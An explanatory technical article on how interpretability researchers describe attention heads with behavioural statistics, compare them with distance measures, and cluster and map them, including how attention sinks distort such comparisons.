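# Grouping attention heads by behaviour with clustering and UMAP

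## What attention heads do and why researchers group them

An attention head is one of the small parallel units that move information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and each develops its function during training rather than being assigned one by an engineer. Researchers group heads that behave alike in the hope of producing something like a parts list of the model. They measure every head over many texts, run a clustering algorithm to group heads with similar measurements, and plot the result with UMAP, an algorithm that places points on a plane so that near neighbours in the original data stay near.

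### Tokens, layers and the attention formula

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the Llama models, whose design many later open models followed, each layer has two blocks (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

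An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that the block's output is the sum of a separate contribution from each head, so it makes sense to study heads individually. However, the input to heads in later layers includes the output of earlier heads.

For every token, a head computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the head computes

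A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Each entry of QKᵀ is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and it is large when the two match. Dividing by √d keeps the gradients that drive training from vanishing, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The softmax exponentiates every number in a row and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row are non-negative and sum to 1. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and hence its weight to 0. The matrix A is the head's attention pattern on that text, and one row of it is an attention row.

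Take the text "the cat, the", with a start marker in front: five tokens in all. Suppose d is 64 and the query of the last "the" has dot products of 16, 8, 24, 8 and 0 with the five keys. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 1, 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 33.9, and division by that total gives the bottom row of this invented pattern:

| Reading token | start | the (1st) | cat | comma | the (2nd) |
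|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the (1st) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| comma | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |
| the (2nd) | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

For most of the text, this head attends to the start marker. At the second "the", it attends instead to "cat", the word that followed the first "the".

### Reading and writing

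The attention pattern determines which tokens a head reads from, while other matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as computing a value vector for each token (v = W_V x), averaging the value vectors with the weights in the attention row, and multiplying the average by an output matrix W_O before adding it to the residual stream. This computation separates into two operations. The pattern A mixes information across tokens, and the product W_O W_V transforms each token's vector in the same way, whichever token it came from.

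Two heads can have the same attention pattern and do different things. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose W_O W_V matrix has large negative eigenvalues. Such a head may be erasing information from the residual stream, but its attention pattern would look the same as that of a head that reinforces the information.

A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee that much information moves. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the text plotted in the paper, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream until an apostrophe appears. A behavioural signature is a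 list of numbers that describes how one head behaves over a set of texts. If it is built from attention patterns alone, it captures where the head reads from but not what it writes.

### Routing strategies and their shapes

A routing strategy is the rule that determines which tokens a head attends to. Each strategy produces a recognisable shape when the head's attention is drawn as a grid, with the attending tokens down the side and the tokens they attend to along the top.

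The simplest is the previous-token head, whose attention pattern is a line one step below the main diagonal. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. They found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did the same with the next token. The causal mask prevents next-token attention in models that generate text. Previous-token and next-token heads are both fixed-offset heads, which attend to the token a set number of places away. Their pattern is a line parallel to the diagonal, or on it when the offset is zero.

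An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and reads the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour, which it calls prefix matching, and by copying, which means that the head's output raises the model's score for the token it has read. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the previous token into each token. The induction head then matches the current token against that information. In ordinary text, its attention pattern shows short diagonal dashes wherever a phrase recurs.

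Researchers get clearer attention patterns by running the model on repeated random tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) used sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and averaged GPT-2 small's attention over 128 such sequences. In the second half, an induction head attends to the token just after the earlier copy of the current one, which is 99 places back, so its attention map shows a long diagonal line. Previous-token heads were mainly in the middle layers, and induction heads were mainly in the middle to late layers. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy itself, were mainly in the early layers. With a similar test on Meta's Llama-3-8B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more in about 3%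 of heads, or roughly thirty, with some scores as high as 0.98.

Attention-sink heads send most of their weight to one token, usually the first, regardless of the text. On an attention map, this appears as a vertical stripe down the first column. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found almost 80% of all attention on the start marker, and strong sinks in 80% of the heads. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that an ordinary token in first position can also draw the weight.

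Researchers still disagree about why models learn this. Barbero and colleagues argue that repeated averaging across many layers would make the vectors of different tokens too alike, and that a sink slows the mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B (for instance, "greatest" to "best"), the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. Their further claim that the sink is necessary for effective long-context learning looks too strong. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports models with no sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, using a gate that can scale each head's output towards zero. Sun and colleagues also suppressed sinks without making the model worse at language modelling. These findings fit together if, as seems likely, a head needs some way to write nothing. Each attention row has to sum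 to 1, so an ungated head must put its weight somewhere, and a token with a tiny value vector adds very little to the output.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same stripe. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position signal, and structure in the key matrix. Other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components.

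If most heads put most of their weight on a sink in the same column, comparing their raw patterns largely means comparing sinks. One remedy is to use content attention, which is the attention left after the sink is removed, rescaled to sum to 1. The bottom row of the table above then becomes 0.10, 0.76, 0.10 and 0.04, which makes the induction behaviour easier to see. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, warns that if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs, conclusions from the remaining attention alone do not seem warranted.

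Delimiter heads also produce vertical stripes, but at punctuation and separators, wherever these fall. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention went to the separator token, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They suspected that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators also hardly altered BERT's output.

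The attention map of a diffuse head is an even grey, with no line or stripe. Clark and colleagues found these heads mostly in the lower layers of BERT. They typically put no more than 10% of their attention on any single word, so their output is close to a plain average of the words in the sentence.

These shapes are much easier to tell apart over a long text than in a single row. At the second "the" of "the cat, the", a previous-token head and a delimiter head both attend to the comma, while an induction head and a head with a fixed offset of two both attend to "cat". In the second half of the repeated random tokens, an induction head is indistinguishable from a head with a fixed offset of 99. The choice of texts therefore affects which heads look alike even before any algorithm is run.

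### Too many heads, and labels made by hand

BERT's base version has 144 heads, few enough for a patient person to look at each. Llama-3-8B has 1,024, in 32 layers of 32. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) reports 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads for the three StarCoder2 code models. Model cards from the Chinese lab Moonshot list 61 layers of 64 heads for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, or 3,904 in total, and 93 layers of 96 heads for *Kimi K3*, or 8,928. Every head also produces a new pattern for every text.

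The last figure overstates how much there is to examine, because only 24 of Kimi K3's layers use softmax attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that never computes a softmax pattern. In the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, those 24 layers read from at most 2,048 selected tokens, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Many other models of late 2026 restrict most of their layers to a window of recent tokens, which confines the pattern to a band along the diagonal. Full attention is still used, for example in a coding model from October 2026 that Raschka also lists, which has 52 layers of 56 heads (2,912 in total).

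Before anyone clustered heads, researchers sorted them by eye or with purpose-built scores. Work on BERT in 2019 sorted heads into a handful of classes based on the shape of their attention patterns. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that under half of the heads fell into the "heterogeneous" class, the one that might hold linguistic structure, and that much of the model produced vertical stripes. Later research on generative models named heads by function. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects about 40 named types and arranges them in four stages modelled on human thinking: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing to express the answer. One head could have more than one of these names, because some, like "previous head", describe where a head attends, while others, like "truthfulness head", describe its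 effect on the answer.

A more serious weakness of hand-made labels is that a score finds only the behaviour its designer had in mind. Repeated random tokens, for example, work well for finding heads that copy token by token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, described a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or meanings and matters for tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A test built from random tokens gives the second kind of head little meaning to copy. Katzy and colleagues, who used an algorithm to sort the patterns, found square-shaped structures that they had not seen documented before, as well as single heads that seem to combine several behaviours.

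Researchers can automate the analysis of attention heads without clustering them. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) score each head from its weights alone, by measuring how strongly it maps one group of vocabulary tokens to another. However, someone still has to specify each operation before it can be measured.

Clustering starts from the heads' behaviour. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, which aims to improve on manual inspection, follows a typical sequence. The researchers run varied texts through the models and save every head's attention patterns. They reduce each pattern to a row of statistics, put the statistics on a common scale and compress them. They then compute a distance between every pair of heads and use the distances to place the heads in a space where similar ones lie close together. When the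 method includes clustering and UMAP, an algorithm also divides the heads into clusters, and UMAP plots each head as a dot on a plane.

Readers who see clumps of dots on a map may infer three things. The first is that the groups exist in the measurements and are not projection artefacts, which are patterns created by the drawing method. The second is that the same heads would group together on other prompts. The third is that the heads in a group do the same job in the model, which would make them a functional group. Kadem and Zheng trace how interpretability researchers came to demand more than observation for claims of this third kind. Attention maps can suggest what a head is for, but testing that requires removing or altering the head and seeing what changes.

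## Describing a head's behaviour with numbers

A clustering algorithm can compare heads only if their behavioural signatures have the same entries in the same order. Typically, the entries are a few statistics of each head's attention patterns, averaged over tokens and texts. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, describes each of a model's 192 heads with four numbers: the attention on the previous token, on tokens that follow an earlier match, on the start marker, and within a window of five tokens. The texts were 50 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Under a causal mask, a head assigns 2,080 weights to a passage of that length, or 104,000 over all 50. The signature reduces these to four numbers, and later steps cannot recover the information lost.

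### Six common statistics

Number the tokens of a text from 1 to n, and write A(i, j) for the weight that token i puts on token j.

| Statistic | Formula | Large when the head |
|---|---|---|
| Row entropy | H(i) = −Σⱼ A(i, j) ln A(i, j) | spreads its attention over many tokens |
| Mean attention distance | D(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) (i − j) | reads from far back |
| Sink mass | average of A(i, 1) over all i | attends to the first token |
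| Previous-token score | average of A(i, i − 1) over i ≥ 2 | attends one place back |
| Induction score | average of A(i, i − L + 1) over the second copy of a block of L random tokens | attends to the token after the earlier copy |
| Output norm | average length of Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j), where v(j) is token j's value vector | writes a large vector |

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) calculates entropy and distance for the heads of GPT-2 small. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy, sink mass and output norm to look for heads that contribute nothing.

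Entropy needs a correction before rows can be compared. It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and ln i when token i spreads its weight evenly over the i tokens it can see, so the maximum rises along the text. Researchers usually divide H(i) by ln i, which puts every row after the first on a scale from 0 to 1. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model that makes predictions from tables, provides an example. One dataset gave each row 4 blocks to attend to and the other gave 35, so the largest possible entropies differed by a factor of about 2.6.

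But the division can make a head's entropy change with position even when its behaviour doesn't. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over four tokens has a raw entropy of 1.39 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) wherever it is in the text, but its normalised entropy falls from 1 at the fourth token to 0.2 at the thousandth. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses the normalised version by default and checks it against alternatives, including the entropy of only the k largest weights and the entropy over only the first 256 positions.

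The statistics complement each other. Suppose, for example, that two heads produce the rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) at the last token of a four-token text. Both rows have an entropy of 0.94 nats, with 0.25 from the 0.7 and 0.23 from each 0.1. The four tokens are 3, 2, 1 and 0 places away, so the mean distances are 2.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.4 and 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.2. For the output, suppose also that the value vectors all point the same way, with length 0.1 for the first token and 1 for the others.

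| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Row entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean distance | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Weight on the first token | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the previous token | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Length of the output | 0.37 | 0.91 |

The two heads have the same entropy, because shuffling a row doesn't change its entropy, but they differ on every other statistic. Heads with similar entropy can also differ in importance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* found two first-layer heads with almost the same entropy, but the model's predictions depended more on one than the other.

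Mean distance can misrepresent where a head attends. A head that splits its attention evenly between the previous token and one 99 places back has a mean distance of 50, though it doesn't attend to the token 50 places back. For a pure sink head, the distance at token i is i − 1, so the average mostly reflects the length of the texts. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs distance with entropy because distance alone doesn't distinguish a head that focuses on one neighbour from a head that spreads its attention over all of them.

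Sink mass measures only attention to the first token, so it misses heads that attend to delimiters. It is also always above zero, because the first token can attend only to itself and so contributes a weight of 1. The previous-token score is also inflated on short texts, because even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives half its weight to the previous token when it reaches the second token. In a long text, the score is close to zero for a head that always attends two tokens back.

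Published definitions of the induction score differ by a column or two of the attention matrix. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, an induction head at the second C should attend to the first D. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* averages the attention on that token. The written definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* instead uses the token before the earlier copy of the current token, which here is B. That may be a slip of wording, but anyone who codes it as written will measure the wrong cell. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses separate scores for the token after the earlier copy (D) and the earlier copy itself (C). Even with the right cell, the score doesn't show whether the head copies the token it attends to. It also makes sense to vary the length of the repeated block, L, between sequences, because otherwise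 a head that always attends L − 1 tokens back scores perfectly.

Output norm is the only one of the six that depends on the value vectors, which matters when choosing heads to remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the outputs of selected heads to zero in 14 models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Selecting heads by sink mass let them remove fewer than 5% on average while staying within 1% of the original accuracy. Using the best of their other scores for each model, usually a version of output norm, let them remove more than 12%. They divided each head's norm by the average for its layer because raw lengths vary so much with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value vector of length 1.0 might be the longest in layer 0 and the shortest in layer 27.

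Two heads with the same output norm can have entirely different outputs. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes a finer measure, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to. The product measures how much each token contributes rather than how much weight it receives. But these contributions don't add up to the output norm, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

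### Averaging over tokens and texts

A head's entropy depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging across texts. If a head puts all its weight on the first of two tokens in one text and on the second in another, both attention rows have an entropy of 0. Averaging the rows first gives (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats and makes a sharply focused head look diffuse. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* therefore calculates entropy for each sample and then averages the results.

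After removing the sink, researchers must also choose how much each token should count. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2 small's attention went to the first token, and they excluded that attention. They then weighted tokens in two different ways, both reasonable. For distance, they pooled all the remaining attention in the corpus, so a token with only 5% of its weight left counted for little. For entropy, they rescaled each token's remaining weights to sum to 1 and dropped tokens that had put over 90% on the sink, because their small remainders would otherwise have had too much influence.

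An average can also hide the fact that a head has two modes. The Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes attends to the start marker almost everywhere else, so its average sink mass on ordinary prose is close to that of a head that does nothing. Averaging only over selected positions can avoid this problem. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trains small transformers on an induction task and measures sink mass only at positions where the model has no basis for a prediction. It classifies a head as a sink head if its sink mass at those positions exceeds 0.9, even if the head does induction elsewhere.

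Another remedy is to record the variation as well as the mean. Vig and Belinkov defined a variability score:

variability = Σ |A(i, j) − Ā(i, j)| / (2 Σ A(i, j))

Here Ā(i, j) is the average weight between positions i and j over all texts, and both sums run over every text and every pair of positions. The score is near 0 when a head's attention depends only on position and rises towards 1 when it depends on the words. GPT-2 small's most position-bound head, which attends to the previous token, scored 0.004. The calculation needs many texts that reach each position, so it used only the first ten tokens of each sentence.

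Some statistics depend much more than others on the choice of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for the cut-off that marks 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model as inactive. For sink mass, it was 0.077 on MMLU questions, 0.109 on WinoGrande (a test of pronoun resolution) and 0.265 on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). For output norm relative to the layer, it stayed between 0.435 and 0.473. Induction scores seem to fall in between. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested a model that handles both text and speech on random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture. The scores had a similar distribution across the heads each time, but their strength varied.

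### Separating sink heads from heads that also route content

A head with high sink mass may put all its attention on the first token, or it may put most of its weight there and the rest on a different token at each position. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) proposes a statistic that distinguishes these two cases.

If each token is given a number, a head replaces the number at token i with an average of the numbers at the tokens that i can attend to, weighted by i's attention row. A pure sink head gives every token the first token's number, which removes all the differences between tokens. A previous-token head moves the numbers along one place, so most of the differences remain. The new statistic roughly counts how many independent patterns of difference remain after the head is applied.

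A standard way to get such a count is from the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which measure how strongly the head transmits each pattern. The trouble is that AᵀA squares the weights, so a column with a lot of attention dominates. For a pure sink on n tokens, the only nonzero eigenvalue is n. Viganò and colleagues correct for this by weighting each token by the average attention it receives, μ(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ A(i, j). With M for the diagonal matrix of these averages, they take the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of

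D = M⁻¹ Aᵀ A / n

and calculate the participation ratio:

PR = (1/n) (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

All the eigenvalues now lie between 0 and 1. The largest is always 1, and its pattern gives every token the same number, which no attention row can change. PR is 1/n if attention removes every other pattern, and it approaches 1 if attention preserves nearly all of them.

A four-token example shows the difference. In the mixed head below, the first two tokens attend only to the first token, while the third and fourth put 0.7 of their attention on the first token and 0.3 on the previous one. Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.

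| Invented head | Sink mass | PR from AᵀA | PR from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sink | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Previous token | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The uncorrected ratio puts the mixed head next to the pure sink. The corrected one puts it about halfway to the previous-token head.

Viganò and colleagues illustrate the same point with four heads from real models: a copying head, a sink head, a sink-biased head that still routes content, and a shifting head that reads from the previous token. Several older statistics gave the sink-biased head about the same score as the sink head. The previous-token score detected the shifting head but missed the copying head, which reads from a different position. PR was high for all three heads that route content and low for the sink head. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 inputs, five older statistics, including attention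 entropy and the previous-token score, had correlations of 0.5 to 1 with sink mass. PR depended on sink mass much less, though a rival statistic from graph theory depended on it least.

PR looks like a useful addition to a signature but a poor replacement for one. It measures how much a head routes but not where it routes from, so copying and shifting heads both score high. It also doesn't account for the value vectors. The copying head had a high PR, but its output had few independent directions, which Viganò and colleagues attribute to the value vectors.

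### Signatures from the weights alone

Every statistic so far depends on the texts. A signature calculated from the model's weights avoids that dependence. The most developed example is MAPS, the method of Elhelo and Geva, which works on what a head writes. It multiplies three matrices:

M = E W_VO U

E is the table that turns vocabulary tokens into vectors, W_VO combines the head's value and output matrices, and U turns vectors back into scores for vocabulary tokens. The entry M(s, t) estimates how strongly the head promotes token t when it attends to token s. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so M has about 2.5 billion entries.

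MAPS reduces this matrix in two ways. The first starts from a list of relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs (France and Paris, Egypt and Cairo) for which the right answer is among the highest entries in the first word's row, usually the top 10 or 25. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score reaches 15%. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of 1,200 heads passed for at least one of the relations tested, as did 5 random matrices of the same kind. In the five other models, no random matrix passed.

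The second way, which needs no list, finds the 30 tokens whose vectors the head enlarges most, looks up the five tokens each one maps to most strongly, and asks GPT-4o to describe the pattern or reply that there is none. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One Pythia head maps weeks to months and months to years.

Five graduate students then checked 272 of the heads and judged that in 80% of cases GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of the errors, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see, which amounts to about 17% of all the heads checked. If the sample is representative, more than a quarter of the labelled heads have labels that a person wouldn't endorse.

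The relation scores have better support. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. The scores also correlate well with what heads write when the model runs, mostly at 0.7 or above in Llama-3.1-8B. But they are computed from weights, so they measure what a head does with a token once it attends to it, not how often that happens. For example, one head in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights. The score based on its actual output was 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 0.92 on a prompt that listed repeated names.

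Other weight-based signatures describe how a head selects which tokens to attend to. A head's query and key matrices combine into one matrix, the QK circuit, which determines how well any two token vectors match. Its singular values show how many directions contribute to the match. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) summarises them as an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry appreciable weight. It labels heads with a low effective rank "retrieval heads", which may need to search the whole context for a few kinds of content. It labels heads with a high effective rank "streaming heads" and restricts them to the first 128 and latest 256 tokens to save memory. A fuller taxonomy represents each head by a histogram of all its squared singular values and clusters the histograms. Heads in the same class have similar distributions of singular values, but further tests are needed to find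 out whether they behave alike.

Describing a head from its weights, without running any text, avoids sampling noise and the need to choose prompts. It also shows behaviours that ordinary text rarely triggers as clearly as common ones. But much of a head's behaviour depends on more than its own weights. An induction head, for example, relies on what an earlier head has written, so its matrices alone don't show what it will attend to. The effective rank in *Autonomy-of-Heads* also leaves out rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position, and so misses much of what could make a head attend to the previous token. MAPS can't express positional behaviour because it describes everything as pairs of vocabulary tokens, and it labels fewer heads in the early layers.

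### How the choice of features limits the groups

Clustering can separate heads only if the chosen features differ between them. With the four numbers in *Through the Bottleneck*, a head that attends to distant commas and one that attends to distant verbs would both score low on everything and be grouped together. They would be grouped because the four numbers don't measure what either head does, not because the heads behave alike.

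Changing the features can change the groups substantially. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each of 12 scores to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B as possibly inactive. Even the two most similar lists had only 58% of their combined heads in common. Less than 19% of the heads on any other score's list were also on the sink-mass list, except for the layer-normalised version of sink mass. A cluster of "inactive heads" would have quite different members depending on which score was in the signature.

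Adding more statistics doesn't necessarily help. Several older statistics correlate closely with sink mass, so a signature made of five or six of them may measure the sink repeatedly. The clusters will then mostly sort heads by how much attention they give the sink. Putting the features on a common scale doesn't remove this duplication.

The same dependence makes some apparent discoveries less impressive. If an induction score is one of the inputs, heads with high scores already lie apart from the rest along that axis, so a cluster that groups them largely reproduces the score. The problem is subtler when researchers choose features because they separate known types of head. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, included entropy partly because induction and fixed-offset heads tend to have less of it. Learned pattern features and susceptibility vectors, which record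 how a head responds to shifts in the data, rely less on hand-picked statistics, but they still depend on which data researchers choose.

A more convincing design clusters the heads on every statistic except the induction score, then checks which clusters contain the heads with high induction scores. This can still fail if the other statistics come from repeated random tokens, because low entropy combined with a mean distance of L − 1 in the second copy of a block is effectively an induction score.

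Properties left out of the signature provide firmer evidence. *Through the Bottleneck* labelled five heads as induction heads from their scores, so it was no surprise that this group existed. But all five were in layer 12, and the layer number wasn't one of the four inputs.

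## Measuring how alike two heads are

Clustering requires a distance between every pair of heads. If each head has a behavioural signature, stored as a list of numbers, this can be the Euclidean distance between two signatures. Many researchers skip the signature and compare attention rows directly, which keeps the information about which tokens each head attends to. The result then depends on the distance formula and, often much more, on whether the rows still include the attention sink.

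### Three ways to compare attention rows

Let p and q be two heads' attention rows for the same token of the same text. Three measures are common:

| Measure | Formula | Identical rows | Rows with no token in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Σ pⱼqⱼ / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) | 1 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | √Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² | 0 | at most 1.41 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/mⱼ) | 0 | 0.69 |

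Here ‖p‖ is the length of p as a vector, √Σ pⱼ², and m is the average of the two rows. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the rows, and Euclidean distance depends on the differences between their weights. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each row is from m, and its maximum is ln 2.

The rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) have the same entropy, but all three measures separate them. Their cosine similarity is 0.31, their Euclidean distance is 0.85, and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.25.

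None of the measures accounts for token order. A head that always attends one place back is as far from a head that always attends two places back as from one that always attends fifty places back. A signature that includes mean attention distance would put the first two much closer together.

Researchers can also compare whole attention patterns. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) flatten each pattern into a list, calculate the cosine similarity between two heads' lists for each prompt, and average over the prompts. They use this to match heads between separately trained copies of a model, which works because each entry refers to the same pair of tokens in every copy. But flattening gives focused rows more influence than diffuse ones. A row with all its weight on one token has Euclidean length 1, while a row spread evenly over 100 tokens has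 length 0.1.

There is no standard measure. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses 1 minus the Pearson correlation, where the correlation is the same as cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compares a matrix norm, Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### The 2019 map of BERT's heads

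Clark and colleagues were among the first to draw a map of a model's heads. For each pair of BERT's 144 heads, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two attention rows at every token and added up the results:

distance(a, b) = Σ over tokens JS(a's row, b's row)

This gives 10,296 distances. The paper plots the heads using multidimensional scaling, which places them on a plane so that the distances between them match the calculated ones as closely as possible. An exact match is rarely possible. For example, three heads can all be the same distance apart on a plane, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot.

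The map showed several clear clusters, many of which matched behaviours Clark and colleagues had already described. Heads in the same layer were often close together. The researchers found this a little surprising, because earlier work on machine translation had improved a model by encouraging its heads to behave differently from one another. They suggested attention dropout as one possible explanation, since randomly setting some attention weights to zero during training might lead a model to learn redundant heads.

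Clark and colleagues don't describe a clustering algorithm, so their clusters were groups they saw on the map. *VTrans* (2024) later used the same procedure to compare BERT with a version pruned by half. Heads in the full model again grouped by layer, while the heads left after pruning were more spread out.

### How the sink can reverse a comparison

Because BERT's middle layers attend so heavily to the separator token, distances between full rows may mostly reflect how much attention each head gives it. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, demonstrate the problem with three heads and three tokens, the first of which is the sink:

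| Token | Head p | Head q | Head r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the sink) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Although p and r have the same sink weight, p divides the rest of its attention as q does, 4 to 1 in favour of the second token, while r divides it 4 to 1 in favour of the third. Removing the sink and rescaling gives the content attention, which is (0.8, 0.2) for both p and q and (0.2, 0.8) for r.

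| Measure | p and q, sink kept | p and r, sink kept | p and q, sink removed | p and r, sink removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |

With the sink, all three measures put p closer to r. Without it, all three put p closer to q.

The reason is easiest to see with Jensen-Shannon divergence. If two heads both put a share s of their attention on the sink, their divergence equals (1 − s) times the divergence of their content attention. Here s is 0.9, so the sink shrinks the difference between p and r tenfold, from 0.193 to 0.019. The difference in sink weight between p and q doesn't shrink this way.

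Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the reversal is general. Suppose that q has the same content attention as p but a smaller sink, and that r has the same sink as p but its content weights are in a different order. If the sink that p and r share is large enough, r is closer to p than q is under all three measures, but q is closer once the sink is removed.

Strong sinks also compress all the distances into a narrow range. If every head puts at least 80% of its attention on the sink, every cosine similarity is above 0.94 and every Jensen-Shannon divergence is below 0.14. Small measurement errors can then change which heads appear to be neighbours.

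### Separating the sink from the content

The same mixture affects entropy. If s is the sink's share of a row, the row's entropy is

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H(content)

where H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. For p, this is 0.325 + 0.1 × 0.500 = 0.375 nats. For q, it is 0.611 + 0.3 × 0.500 = 0.761. The entropy of q is twice that of p, although their content attention is identical.

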